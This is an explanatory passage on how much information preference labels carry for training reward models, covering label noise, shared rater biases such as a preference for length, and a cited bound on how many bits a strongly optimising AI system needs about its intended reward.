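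For Liu and colleagues' Llama results, this calculation gives 0.176 bits of usable information per pair for the model trained on exact probabilities and 0.172 for the one trained on two-level labels. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, although the models' RewardBench accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. The gap can be small in bits and large on RewardBench because the bits are calculated for new pairs from the same source as the training data, while RewardBench contains other kinds of pairs.

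### Why many weak labels can train a good model

A reward model doesn't need an accurate label for every response, because it learns patterns that many responses share. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one response cites a source and the other doesn't, and raters choose the one with the source 70% of the time. Each choice gives only 0.12 bits about which kind of response people favour, but all 1,000 together are enough to estimate the reward for citing a source at 0.85, with a standard error of 0.07.

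Random errors in choices shrink the fitted reward. If raters toss a coin for a fifth of these pairs, the share falls from 70% to 66% and the fitted reward falls from 0.85 to 0.66. The model still favours the right kind of response, but less strongly than people do. When a model is trained on scores with squared error, random errors that average zero make the fitted score less precise but don't change it on average.

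Afsharrad and colleagues tested a reward model's tolerance for noise by replacing some of the labels with random ones. With 25% replaced, the model did as well on RewardBench as with clean data, even though that would cut the information per choice from 0.28 to 0.15 bits for a rater who is right 80% of the time. The model still learned something useful with 50% replaced.

Cleaner labels can still help. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which raters disagreed widely, their scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using every rater's answer instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3. Each score again comes from a single model, but the drops suggest that adding noisy labels to a small dataset doesn't always help.

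A bias that raters share, by contrast, does not average out, and the model learns it more firmly from more labels. If raters choose the response that cites a source 55% of the time, although it is no better, the bias is barely detectable in 100 pairs, but from 10,000 the model learns to give an extra reward of 0.20 for citing a source. Liu and colleagues' theory excludes this problem by assuming that labels are right on average. They illustrate the assumption with a 1907 report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

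Some shared biases do little harm to a reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they remembered the second one better. If the order of the responses is random, this preference only adds noise, because the reward model scores each response without its position as an input. A preference for length or confident wording does more damage because it depends on the response itself. Afsharrad and colleagues' other noise test, which moved labels by one level and barely affected performance, doesn't address this kind of bias.

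### How many bits an objective needs

If an AI system optimises a reward strongly enough, even a good reward model may not contain enough information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the mutual information between the reward a designer intends and the reward a highly capable system actually maximises. For the result to stay above a chosen safety threshold,

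bits about the intended reward ≥ D / a

Here a is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that the system could bring about the single easiest outcome if it tried. D is a divergence in bits that grows as the safety threshold gets further from the performance expected from pursuing an arbitrary reward. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.5, the expected performance from pursuing an arbitrary reward is 0.01, and a is one in a million. D is then 2.3 bits, and the designer must convey at least 2.3 million bits.

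A reward model can't learn more bits about the intended reward from a set of choices than the choices contain. The 7,118 pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* can supply at most 7,118 bits as plain choices. At 0.28 bits per choice, 2.3 million bits would take more than 8 million choices, even if no choice repeated information from another. But not all the bits have to come from ratings, because a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a lot from ordinary text about what people want.

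The bound also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because similar responses tend to have similar quality, which is why weak labels train good reward models. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number of bits could remain enormous if the system can reach only a tiny fraction of these groups. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

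The requirement applies to a system that maximises its reward without restraint. Developers often limit optimisation by keeping the trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with tight enough limits and under mild conditions, training on a reward that carries very few bits can still improve on the untrained system.
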